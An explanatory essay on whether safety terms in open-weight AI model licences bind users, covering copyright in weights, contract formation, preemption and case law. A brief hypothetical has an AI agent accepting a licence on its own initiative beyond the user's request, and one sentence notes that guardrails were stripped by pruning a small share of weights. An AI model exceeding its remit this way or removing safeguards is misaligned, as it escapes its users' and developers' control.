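# Legal ways to impose safety conditions on released AI model weights

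## Released weights and why a copyright licence may not bind their users

A trained AI model is a file of numbers. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to it, while others publish it so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model. Some of those who publish attach conditions, such as bans on building weapons with the model or removing its safeguards. They usually write these conditions into a copyright licence, as programmers have done for decades with software. But the numbers probably aren't protected by copyright. If they aren't, a developer who wants the conditions to bind anyone has to rely instead on contract law, trade secrets, the rules of the websites that host models, export controls, computer misuse law, or statutes that forbid the harmful use directly.

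### What a developer publishes, and on what terms

A model's weights are numbers that start at random values and are repeatedly adjusted during training to make the model's predictions slightly better. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) describes the finished weights as the formula for the billions of numerical operations that turn a question into an answer. The weights do nothing until a separate program, the inference software, reads them and carries out the arithmetic. Anyone who holds the weights can usually rewrite that program without much trouble.

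An open-weight release is the publication of a model's weights for anyone to download, with or without conditions. A developer who instead offers the model through a website can monitor users and close the accounts of those who misbehave. After an open-weight release, the developer has no accounts to close and can't rely on the refusals it trained into the model, because anyone who has the weights can change them. Researchers have removed a model's guardrails by pruning only three percent of its weights. Henderson and Lemley point out that the developer is left with looking for misuse and then taking legal action.

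A safety term is a licence clause that forbids a harmful use or requires the user to keep a safeguard. The lists of forbidden uses are similar across companies and cover crime, violence and weapons, harassment, invasions of privacy, impersonation, election interference, and medical or legal advice that no professional has checked. A Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) permits reuse of the model but bans a list of uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same ban. The image generator Stable Diffusion was released under one in 2022.

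Most published models carry no safety terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the repository Hugging Face as of January 2026. Of these, 425 had an explicit licence, but only 106 had an acceptable-use policy. About 61 percent came under permissive open-source licences, chiefly Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let people use the model for anything. Whether safety terms bind users is therefore a question for about a fifth of the popular models, though that fifth includes Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families.

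### Where a software licence gets its force

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute a work. Anyone else who copies a program without permission infringes, even if they have never dealt with the author. A licence gives that permission, and the author can limit it. If a programmer lets anyone copy her code for non-commercial purposes only, and a company copies it into a product for sale, she can sue for infringement without showing that the company agreed to anything. This makes a copyright licence much more useful than a contract for a file that passes from person to person, because a contract binds only the people who made it.

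Lawyers distinguish between conditions and covenants in a licence. Breaching a condition ends the permission to copy, so any further copying infringes copyright, while breaching a covenant lets the licensor sue only under contract law. Open-source developers rely on *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen had given away software for running model railways, on terms that required later users to credit the source and note their changes. A commercial rival copied files from it and left out the notices. The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, held that the terms of such a licence are enforceable copyright conditions. The classification mattered because someone who gives software away has little financial loss to prove in a contract suit.

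In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, held that breaching a licence term can amount to copyright infringement only if the term is connected to a right that copyright grants. MDY sold a bot that played the online game World of Warcraft for its users, which Blizzard's terms forbade. Running a bot breaks the game's rules but does not infringe Blizzard's rights to copy, adapt or distribute its software, so the court treated the ban as a covenant. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into copyright infringement by banning it in the licence.

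Safety terms fit the nexus requirement poorly even if copyright protects the weights, because most of them restrict how people use a model and have little to do with copying it.

### Why the numbers probably have no copyright

US copyright needs a human author. In March 2023, the US Copyright Office explained how it applies this rule to AI. It looks for a person who had "creative control" of the result and gave it its expressive form. The Office compares someone who types a prompt into an image generator to someone who commissions a painting, because they describe what they want and the machine determines how to produce it. The courts have backed the basic rule. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the applicant wanted to register an image that his system had made with no human contribution, and the federal appeals court in Washington turned him down in March 2025. The court reasoned that the Copyright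 Act exists to encourage creativity, according to a mediator's article in Daily Journal, *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, according to *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026). That refusal sets no precedent, but it leaves the appeals court's decision standing.

*Thaler* concerned a picture, but Henderson and Lemley argue that the same reasoning probably rules out copyright in weights. Developers choose the network design, the data and the training method, but the training process determines the individual numbers. Nobody decides that a particular matrix in the third layer should contain 0.1 followed by 1.2. A developer who wants a model with a certain political outlook, for example, collects texts that express it and trains the model until its answers lean that way.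 The developer's influence over any single number is at least as remote as a prompter's influence over a single brush stroke in a generated picture.

The human-author rule leaves some room for copyright in machine-made work. The Copyright Office first refused and then registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image composed entirely of AI-generated parts, after the applicant showed how much control had gone into placing each one. A developer might make a similar argument about weights, because researchers can now edit certain behaviours of a model by directly changing its internals. However, such edits change only a small part of the model, and training still produces the rest. A thin copyright in the edits might be enforceable against someone who copies the whole file, edits included, but nobody has tested this.

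Copyright may also not cover weights because they are functional. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act denies protection to any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", whatever form it takes, and weights look very much like a procedure for getting from an input to an output. Courts have long refused to protect the parts of a program that its function dictates, as the Second Circuit did in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). Henderson and Lemley concede that this argument faces a difficulty, because in most of those cases the defendant had copied one functional piece, such as an interface, and written everything else afresh, whereas people who download weights copy all of them.

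The developer's best reply starts from that difference. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a company had copied Apple's operating system programs into its own computers. The copied programs were in object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes, which people don't read. The Third Circuit held that copyright protected them. A file can therefore have copyright even if it consists only of digits, is unreadable to people, and exists only to make a machine run. The developer can argue that a file of weights should be treated no worse.

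Henderson and Lemley distinguish object code from weights by its origin. A programmer writes source code in a language that people can read, and a compiler translates it into object code, which preserves the programmer's expression. Weights have no human-written original of this sort. They are not a translation of the training script, because the same script run on different data gives different numbers. A developer could argue that the script and data together are the source and that training is the compiler. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a blog post on European law, raises the similar possibility that high-level control over training is enough for authorship. But the post also acknowledges that the outcome of training is very often unpredictable and uninterpretable, which makes it harder to call the weights the developer's own expression.

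Henderson and Lemley seem to be right about authorship. Their argument about function is weaker, because object code is also functional and the court in Apple v. Franklin still held that it could be copyrighted. If a US court ever finds copyright in weights, it will probably be because someone persuaded it that a human made them in a sense sufficient for authorship.

A developer could also claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of the training data. US law protects a compilation only if someone selected or arranged its contents with a little creativity, and in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) the Supreme Court refused to protect a telephone directory that lacked it. A developer that scrapes everything it can from the internet and filters it automatically does not obviously meet this standard, and it seldom owns the texts. Alternatively, a developer could write some text of its own, train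 the model until it memorises the text, and argue that anyone who copies the weights copies the text. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict that US courts will find a copy of a work inside a model only where the work is straightforward to extract. The developer's planted text might pass that test. But more than a hundred pending lawsuits accuse AI companies of infringement, and it would help many of the plaintiffs if a developer argued that its models contain copies of what they memorised. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any developer would make that argument in court.

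Legal scholars report similar obstacles under Canadian and EU law. In a case about software interfaces, the EU's Court of Justice held that expression dictated by technical function is not original. The Wolters Kluwer post describes this as the hardest objection to overcome in claiming copyright in weights.

### Code, patents and databases

Developers generally do hold a copyright in the inference software they publish alongside the weights, and they could license it on condition that users obey the safety terms. But many other programs can load the weights of popular models, and a user who switches to one of them copies none of the developer's code. A developer could publish weights in a format that only its own program reads. Other programmers would then work out the format and write a compatible program, and Henderson and Lemley think the law would let them. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021),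 the Supreme Court held that Google's reuse of a programming platform's interface was fair use, and a lower court has gone further and treated such interfaces as ineligible for copyright protection.

Patents, like copyright, bind people who have agreed to nothing. But they cover inventions such as machines and processes, not lists of numbers such as model weights. A developer could patent a new training method or network design and sue people who use it without a licence, provided the method or design is new, not obvious, and used when somebody runs the model. It would have to do this separately in each country. Much of what goes into an ordinary model is already public knowledge, so no one can now patent it. Claiming patents on whatever the model later invents would not help much either. In guidance of February 2024, since replaced, the US Patent and Trademark Office accepted that a person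 who trains a system to solve a specific problem might count as an inventor of the solution, but not a person who merely owns or oversees the system. Henderson and Lemley read this as a rule that could prevent makers of general-purpose models from counting as inventors.

In the European Union, but not the United States, a database maker who has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of them for 15 years (Directive 96/9). Whether this right covers weights depends largely on *BHB v William Hill*, in which the Court of Justice held that money spent collecting existing material counts as investment but money spent creating the material does not. The British Horseracing Board therefore could not count what it spent drawing up its own lists of runners. Training looks like creation, since the weights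 did not exist beforehand. The Wolters Kluwer post, which favours protection, argues that the weights represent information already present in the training data, or else that training structures and so "presents" that data. Both arguments stretch the Directive's wording. A database must also consist of independent items that keep their informative value when separated, and a single weight out of billions has no such value, although the Court has read the definition broadly enough to include a topographical map. If the argument for protection succeeded, the right would extend to modified models that still contain a substantial part of the original. However, only makers based in the EU can hold the right, so an American developer could not use it.

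### What courts have decided

As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether anyone owns copyright in a model's weights. In a machine-learning conference paper that year, Chae and colleagues found no settled precedent and thought copyright protection unlikely. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports that programmers have not yet agreed on whether standard open-source licences can govern weights.

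Two European judgments of November 2025 addressed whether model weights contain other people's works, not whether the developer owns copyright in the weights. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court held that song lyrics a model had memorised were reproducibly present in the model. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* treats the two rulings as directly contradictory. The London case was on appeal in February 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026). A developer could lose on this question, as OpenAI did in Munich, and still own no copyright in the weights.

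China has come closest to recognising copyright in model weights. In March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, the company behind the Chinese version of TikTok, against a rival that had taken the structure and parameters of a model for turning selfies into cartoons. But National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025) reports that the court protected the model under unfair competition law, not copyright.

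The closest thing to a test of copyright in model weights in the United States ended without a judgment. Meta used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which lets copyright owners ask websites to remove infringing copies, to send takedown notices to unofficial pages hosting its Llama model. Copies kept spreading, some recipients contested the notices, and Meta gave up. As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over a responsible-use term, even where misuse was clear. Their well-argued view that weights are "likely to be unprotectable in most cases" is therefore a prediction about how courts would rule.

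### A model with four safety terms

Suppose that a developer in California makes an open-weight release under a licence with four safety terms:

- The weapons term: nobody may use the model to develop weapons or to carry out cyberattacks.
- The safeguards term: nobody may remove the refusals and other protections built into the model.
- The watermark term: users must keep the mechanism that marks the model's output as AI-generated.
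- The pass-on term: anyone who shares the model, modified or not, must impose the same terms on the recipient.

The model then reaches four parties. A first downloader takes the weights from the developer's page and accepts the terms. A second-hand user gets a copy from the first downloader without accepting the terms. A company in another country fine-tunes the model, training the weights further on its own data, and releases the result. A hosting platform stores copies and serves them to the public.

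If weights had copyright, the developer would have a claim against all four users, because each copies the file and would need its permission. The licence terms would still differ in strength. Under the nexus test of *MDY v. Blizzard*, the pass-on term looks like a valid condition because it governs distribution, which copyright reserves to the owner. The safeguards term probably qualifies too, because removing a safeguard adapts the work. Whether the watermark term qualifies depends on where the watermark sits. If training has built it into the weights, removing it is also adaptation. If a separate program adds it, the developer may own copyright in that program, but the user can avoid both that copyright and the watermark by running the model on other software. The weapons term, which most people would least like to see fail, is the weakest. Someone who plans a cyberattack with the model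 need not copy it in any way that the licence does not already allow, so a court that follows *MDY* would probably treat the ban as a covenant, like the ban on bots in that case.

If copyright does not protect the weights, the second-hand user, the foreign company and the platform do not need the developer's permission to copy them, and the developer has no claim against them for copying without it. The first downloader did make a promise, but whether the developer can enforce it depends on how the developer obtained it and on whether a US court would hold that federal copyright law overrides it.

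## Writing the safety terms and getting downloaders to agree

To hold the first downloader to the licence, the developer must prove that the downloader agreed to it. Online contracts follow the same rules as paper ones. In California, the user must have known, or had good reason to know, of the terms and must have done something that showed agreement.

### Posted terms, sign-in notices and clicks

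US courts sort online terms by how the user supposedly accepts them. Browsewrap terms sit somewhere on a website, and anyone who uses the site is taken to agree. Courts consistently refuse to enforce these, according to the Ninth Circuit in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025). Clickwrap terms require the user to tick a box or press a button to accept, and courts routinely enforce them. Sign-in notices, which fall in between, are lines of text near a button telling users that they accept the linked terms by signing up. A court will enforce the terms only if the notice is reasonably conspicuous and the user then does something that unambiguously shows agreement.

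Katherine Chabolla bought a discounted month of gym classes from ClassPass in January 2020 and later sued over renewal charges. ClassPass argued that she had agreed to arbitration. She had passed through three screens, each with a link to the terms in small type. On the first, the notice was below a "Sign up with Facebook" button, where someone entering an email address had little reason to look. Under the notice on the second, she agreed "by signing up", but the only button was labelled "Continue". On the third, the words "I agree to the Terms of Use" appeared above a button labelled "Redeem now", but nothing explained that pressing it meant agreeing. Two of the three judges held that she had not agreed to the terms on any of the screens, and that the three notices were not adequate when combined either.

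Judge Bybee dissented because he thought three notices and three clicks were enough, and he warned that companies would have to change designs the court had previously approved. The court reached the same result in *Godun v. JustAnswer* that April, though one judge urged it to rethink its approach, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*. The court may therefore relax its test, but a developer can satisfy even the strict version by stating, right next to the button, that clicking it means accepting the terms.

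Some model licences treat access or use as agreement. Meta's policy for its Llama 4 models, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy 2025*, opens with a statement to that effect, and NVIDIA (2025) put a similar one in its Open Model License Agreement. Such a statement doesn't inform people who never open the document. If a page offers a download button and a licence link in the corner, a court would probably treat the terms as browsewrap. Many programmers don't even see the page, because a one-line command in a script can fetch a model by name.

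Browsewrap can still bind people who actually know the terms. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio queried a database of domain names every day and admitted knowing the conditions attached to the results. The Second Circuit held that Verio could not keep taking the data while denying that it had agreed to those conditions. A company whose lawyers have reviewed a model's licence would be in much the same position.

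The kind of transaction also matters. The Chabolla majority reasoned that people who open an account for a continuing service should expect terms, while people who make a single purchase have less reason to look for them. A free download resembles a single purchase. Professional developers know that software comes with licences, so a court might expect more of them than of a gym customer, but relying on this would be unwise when a checkbox is so easy to add.

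### The gate and its records

A gated download requires the user to log in, request access or accept terms before getting the file. On Hugging Face, a developer can display the licence, add questions and checkboxes, and approve requests automatically or by hand. The site gives the developer a list of who requested access and when. Software can fetch the files only with a token tied to an approved account. Meta has distributed Llama models through gates like this.

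The party relying on an agreement has to prove it, and a list of names may not be enough. In Chabolla, the evidence included reconstructed images of the web pages, which ClassPass's marketing director vouched for. Neither side disputed the images, but another defendant might. *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation?* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a later dispute with the same company in which the customer had passed through two screens in 2019 and another in 2023. A developer should therefore keep a dated copy of each version of the gate, including the button's wording, along with the exact licence text, the account, the time of acceptance and a digital fingerprint of the file it delivered.

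Licence text needs particular care when some of its terms are in a separate document. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* incorporates its safety terms by linking to an acceptable-use policy. If Meta changed that page, a downloader could argue that the old version still applied. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), the Ninth Circuit refused to bind a customer to new terms that a telephone company had posted on its website without telling him.

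Another difficulty is that a user's acceptance may not bind their employer. Hugging Face grants access to individuals, so the record may show only that one engineer clicked. NVIDIA defines "You" to include the company that the user represents, but this doesn't prove the engineer had authority to bind it. The gate should require users to state whom they are accepting for and to provide a work address.

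### When an AI agent clicks "I agree"

Increasingly, a program rather than a person clicks to accept the terms. US statutes on electronic commerce partly address this. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court cannot deny effect to a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Nearly every state, including California, has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms.

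These statutes do not settle when an agent's action is attributable to its user. Suppose someone tells an agent to find a suitable model, download it and fine-tune it. Accepting a licence is an ordinary step in that task, and a court would probably hold the user to the licence. If the user asked only for a comparison of benchmark scores, and the agent accepted a licence because it had decided to run the tests itself, the user has a better defence.

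Courts have ruled on agreements made through simpler programs. The Second Circuit bound Verio even though its daily queries were automated. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal treated contracts made between trading programs as contracts between the people who used them. It decided whether a mistake undid the trades by looking at what the programmer had known. But those programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. An AI agent may accept terms that neither its maker nor its user foresaw, which makes the programmer's knowledge less useful for deciding such cases.

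A developer can avoid much of this argument by emailing the terms to the account holder after each acceptance and asking anyone who disagrees to delete the file. A user who reads the email and keeps running the model is in a position more like Verio's.

### Clauses that a court can apply

Even after a downloader has agreed to the terms, the developer still has to show that the downloader's conduct falls within a ban. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 restrictions offered by a public generator of RAIL licences and compares them with the terms of well-known models. The wording varies a lot in precision. The BigScience OpenRAIL-M licence forbids using a model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Defamation has a legal definition, but "disparage" could cover ordinary satire. Another clause in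 the generator forbids letting a system talk to people on its own unless they have been told that it is a machine and have consented. A judge could read the logs to decide whether someone breached that clause.

Making a weapons clause more specific can leave gaps. The generator's broad version bans use "for weaponry or warfare", which might cover a company that clears landmines. A narrower one bans "building or optimizing military weapons", which might not cover a terrorist making a bomb at home. The Californian developer in the earlier example could improve its weapons term by naming chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, adding explosives meant to injure people, and banning access to computers without their owners' permission. The permission wording would still let security testers work for clients who hired them.

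Clauses that refer to the law in general are hard to apply. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires users to comply with applicable laws, and its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids them to interact with tools "designed to generate unlawful content". A court would have to decide which country's law applies and whose intentions determine what a tool was designed to do, since many image generators can produce unlawful pictures without having been built for it. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, complained in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that such restrictions "may be well intended in some cases but are difficult to interpret". The ambiguity also hurts the developer, because courts often interpret unclear terms against whoever wrote the contract.

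The licences for some current releases don't ban harmful uses. NVIDIA's catalogue lists GLM-5.3 Flash, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, under the permissive MIT licence. According to NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* page, downloads from the catalogue also come under NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement, but that agreement doesn't ban harmful uses either.

### Bans on removing safeguards

NVIDIA has rewritten its safeguards clause several times. Under the April 2025 version, a user who bypassed, disabled or reduced the "efficacy" of any safety guardrail in the model automatically lost all rights under the licence. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. Read literally, the clause could therefore have ended the licence of a company that had only fine-tuned the model on its product catalogue.

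By October 2025, NVIDIA had added an exception for users who put in place "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". A business could now replace the built-in filter with its own, but the position of researchers remained unclear. A researcher who removes a model's refusals to learn how easily it can be done, or what the model can do without them, usually has no reason to replace them. She might argue that an isolated laboratory computer is the appropriate guardrail for her use case, but the clause does not mention research.

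Henderson and Lemley argue that terms like these deter good-faith research, and they count this among the reasons courts should not enforce them. No developer seems to have sued anyone over a safety term, so the deterrent effect must come from the possibility of a suit. That possibility probably deters university researchers more than criminals, because researchers are more likely to read licences and to have an employer's lawyers to satisfy.

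Better drafting would remove most of the problem. The Californian developer could let anyone disable safeguards to test or improve them, provided that they keep the altered weights private, obey the weapons term and report serious flaws. The ban would then apply to publishing a model without its safeguards or using one to cause harm. It would also be easier to enforce, because publication leaves evidence, unlike most private experiments.

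### Unfair and surprising terms in Europe

European law regulates the content of standard terms more closely. Under EU Directive 93/13, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive protects only consumers, but the German Civil Code also protects businesses, though to a lesser extent. Under section 305c of the code, a clause does not become part of the contract if it is so unusual that the other side had no reason to expect it. Under section 307, a clause is void if it puts the other side at an unreasonable disadvantage, and lack of clarity can be enough to create one. German courts generally strike out an excessive clause and apply the ordinary statutory rules, rather than narrow the clause to what would have been lawful.

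Where German law governs the licence, a ban on building biological weapons should survive, because it wouldn't surprise users or take away anything they could fairly want. NVIDIA's guardrail clause of April 2025 would be at greater risk, because it ended all rights under the licence if the guardrails were weakened at all, even by accident. In 2004 a Munich court reviewed the GNU General Public License, a widely used open-source licence, as a set of standard terms and upheld the clause that ends a user's rights on breach, but the programmers in that case owned copyright in the code. The courts' refusal to trim an overbroad clause is a good reason to put each ban in its own clause, so that a court can strike out one and leave the others in force.

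In its Llama 4 policy, Meta avoids part of the problem by withholding the licence for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people living in the EU and companies based there. They may still use products that other companies build on these models.

### How common the restrictions are

McDuff and colleagues collected licence information for 1,704,180 models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. They report that 12.1 percent had licences with use restrictions, which they group as RAIL licences, and 61.5 percent had open-source licences. These must be shares of the licensed models, because 61.5 percent of the whole collection would be more than a million. That makes roughly 79,000 models with use restrictions, or under 5 percent of the collection. Chae and colleagues found that restrictions are more common among the most popular models.

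The study describes adoption as increasing, but it also cites earlier work in which the share of restricted models rose from almost zero to over 20 percent in the 18 months from mid-2022. Unless the two counts used different denominators, that share has since fallen, even if the number of restricted models has grown.

McDuff and colleagues also examined 308 licences that people made with the generator between March 2024 and May 2025. The generator makes ten clauses compulsory, including one against weaponry and warfare, so all 308 licences ban them. The optional clauses are better evidence of what people wanted. The most popular, against intentionally deceiving others, appeared in 25 percent of the licences, and a more detailed weapons clause appeared in 17 percent.

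Several large developers have moved away from restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted uses of its V3 model, then released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In April 2026, NVIDIA issued a new agreement with no guardrail clause or ethics terms, though it kept a clause that ends the licence of anyone who sues over copyright or patents in the model (NVIDIA, 2026). The following month, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, announced that NVIDIA would use the permissive OpenMDW-1.1 licence for future releases in four model families, including Nemotron (Linux Foundation, 2026). The start-up Arcee AI moved its existing models to the same licence (Arcee AI, *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1*).

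Licences have moved both towards and away from use restrictions. Stable Diffusion went from a RAIL licence to an open-source one and back. In August 2026, the law firm Cooley advised clients in *Unlocking the Weights* that open-weight licences were becoming more customised, though it gave no figures. The analyst Stephen O'Grady surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and found 40 that were not closed. According to TechTarget, half of those 40 were classed as "weights available", which means they may carry use restrictions.

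Customers seem to be part of the reason for the shift. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget he thought NVIDIA wanted a simple licence that everybody could understand, so that it would no longer have to answer everyone's questions. A developer loses users when customers' lawyers need a week to interpret a safety term, and it gains little from the term if it never intends to sue.

### The quarrel with open source

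The RAIL project began in 2019. Its founders worried that researchers were releasing AI without considering how people might misuse it. They were partly inspired by the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, a summary of a webinar with some of the licences' authors, they wanted the AI community to regulate itself and establish norms. A licence with use restrictions also gives a worried developer an option between releasing a model unconditionally and not releasing it. McDuff and colleagues note that a French government centre of expertise on digital regulation prefers models that are highly open but whose licences prohibit unethical use.

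The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, rejects restrictions on use in anything called open source. Under its *The Open Source AI Definition*, people must be free to use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission", and the same rule applies to weights on their own. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, it objects that the Llama licence discriminates against some users and restricts fields of activity. An early draft of the AI definition treated responsible use, including government regulation, as "a separate conversation", so the organisation can hold this position without thinking that every use of a model should be legal.

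The licensing manager of the Free Software Foundation, a campaign group, called RAIL licences unethical as well as nonfree in April 2026, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. The foundation argues that these licences give developers power over users without giving users the training data and source code they need to control their own computing.

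Much of this disagreement is about who should decide which uses are harmful. RAIL's supporters are willing to let the developer decide, at least until there is legislation, while the Open Source Initiative would leave the decision to governments. The Initiative's objection to the name is hard to answer, because "open source" has for decades meant freedom to use software for any purpose. Some participants in the webinar proposed "responsible source" for models with restrictions. The name doesn't affect whether a downloader who clicked "I agree" made a binding promise, but it may matter more under the EU's AI Act. As Cooley notes, the Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some of the documentation that other providers must produce, so a developer that adds use restrictions needs to check whether it still qualifies for the exemption.

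## When US copyright law overrides the contract

In the United States, state law enforces the promise a downloader makes by clicking "I agree." Copyright law is federal, and under the Constitution federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. A developer can therefore prove that a downloader accepted the safety terms and broke them, and still lose because the judge thinks the developer is using a contract to get rights that Congress chose not to give it. This is an obvious argument to make against a developer whose weights have no copyright.

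Preemption takes two forms. Express preemption comes from section 301 of the Copyright Act, which describes the state-law claims that the Act displaces. Conflict preemption applies whenever enforcing state law would obstruct what Congress was trying to do, even without an express provision.

### The test in section 301

Before the 1976 Copyright Act, state law protected unpublished works and federal law protected published ones. Congress replaced this with a single federal system, and section 301 of the Act bars states from running their own copyright systems alongside it. The Act displaces a state-law claim only if the material comes within copyright's subject matter and the right claimed is "equivalent" to one that copyright reserves to the owner, such as the right to copy, adapt or distribute a work.

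A claim is not equivalent to a copyright infringement claim if the plaintiff must also prove an extra element that makes it different in kind. Copyright law generally doesn't override trade secret claims, for example, because the plaintiff must prove that the defendant betrayed a confidence. Having to prove that the defendant copied on purpose doesn't make a claim different in kind, because the claim is still about copying.

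### Why material without copyright can still be caught

Courts read copyright's subject matter broadly, so it may include weights that have no copyright. According to the congressional report on the 1976 Act, states cannot protect a type of work that copyright covers, even if the particular work is too unoriginal to qualify. Without this rule, a state could give a telephone company the control over its listings that the Supreme Court refused in *Feist*.

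In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), Judge William Alsup applied this reasoning to follower lists on the social network X. X Corp. acknowledged that such lists were generally too unoriginal for copyright, and argued that copyright law therefore couldn't override its terms about them. Alsup replied that the Copyright Act can override terms even about material it doesn't protect, quoting earlier decisions that the shadow cast by the Act's preemption is "notably broader than the wing" of its protection.

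Weights may well fall within the subject matter covered by section 301 of the Copyright Act, even if copyright doesn't protect them. The Act's definition of literary works includes works expressed in numbers, and the Ninth Circuit treats written-down ideas as part of copyright's subject matter even though copyright never protects ideas. If weights lack copyright because they are functional, the same reasoning probably applies to them. If they lack it because no human wrote them, the developer has a better argument that section 301 doesn't apply. The section covers "works of authorship", and the numbers in a model may have no author, whereas even a telephone directory has authors, however uncreative. No court appears to have decided this. The argument would also be awkward for a developer whose licence claims copyright in the weights.

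### Whether a promise is enough

The appeals courts disagree about whether a contract is itself an extra element, which the law firm Skadden (2024) describes as a circuit split. The facts of the two leading cases are uncomfortably close to a developer's situation.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company had copied the listings in more than 3,000 telephone directories onto compact discs. It sold a cheap version under a licence that forbade commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold access to the listings online. The Seventh Circuit assumed that the listings had no copyright and enforced the licence anyway. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that a copyright is a right against the world, while a contract affects only the people who made it, so someone who found the disc in the street could ignore the licence. But Easterbrook declined to hold that every claim labelled "contract"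 escapes preemption.

*ML Genius v. Google* (2022) reached the opposite result. Genius runs a website of song lyrics that its users transcribe. It hid a pattern of apostrophes in its transcriptions, and the pattern turned up in Google's search results. Songwriters and publishers own the copyright in the lyrics, so Genius couldn't sue for infringement. It sued instead for breach of its terms of service, which banned commercial copying. The Second Circuit held that copyright law preempted the claim. The court reasoned that a promise not to copy gave Genius much the same right as a copyright would. The ruling was a summary order, which later courts in the circuit don't have to follow, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2023.

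Some courts look at what the defendant promised to do. In *Wrench v. Taco Bell* (2001), the Sixth Circuit allowed a claim based on a promise to pay for an idea, but noted that the Copyright Act would preempt a claim based only on a promise not to reproduce or distribute a work. This approach seems the most sensible because it doesn't let a plaintiff escape section 301 just by restating copyright's exclusive rights in a form contract.

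The Ninth Circuit, whose law would matter most to a Californian developer, is fairly reluctant to let copyright law override contracts. In *Altera v. Clear Logic* (2005), a maker of programmable chips licensed its design software on condition that customers used the resulting files only with its own chips. A competitor persuaded customers to send it the files so that it could make compatible chips. The court held that copyright law didn't preempt the chipmaker's claim for interference with those licences, because the claim concerned how people used the files, not whether they copied the software. Most safety terms for model weights also restrict how people use a computer-generated file.

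### Suits over scraping for AI training

Several recent rulings on preemption come from suits against AI companies for scraping, the automated collection of material from websites. Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had taken users' posts to train the chatbot Claude. The claims included breach of Reddit's user agreement. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright, but Judge Trina Thompson sent it back in March 2026. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), she found that the posts came within copyright's subject matter but that the contract claim had extra elements, because the agreement restricted methods of access and banned conduct that impaired Reddit's technical infrastructure.

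That ruling is weak support for a model developer. Thompson was deciding only which court should hear the case, and federal judges must refuse such a transfer if they have any doubt about it (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). Anthropic could still raise preemption as a defence in the state court, and it did so in June 2026, arguing that Reddit was trying to enforce rights "equivalent to, but in conflict with" copyright (MLex, 2026, *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues*). At a hearing that August, the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's argument about protecting users' privacy but did not indicate how he would rule (Miller, 2026, *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*). The facts also differ, because someone who runs downloaded weights on their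 own computer places no load on the developer's servers, so the developer couldn't rely on the extra elements that Thompson found.

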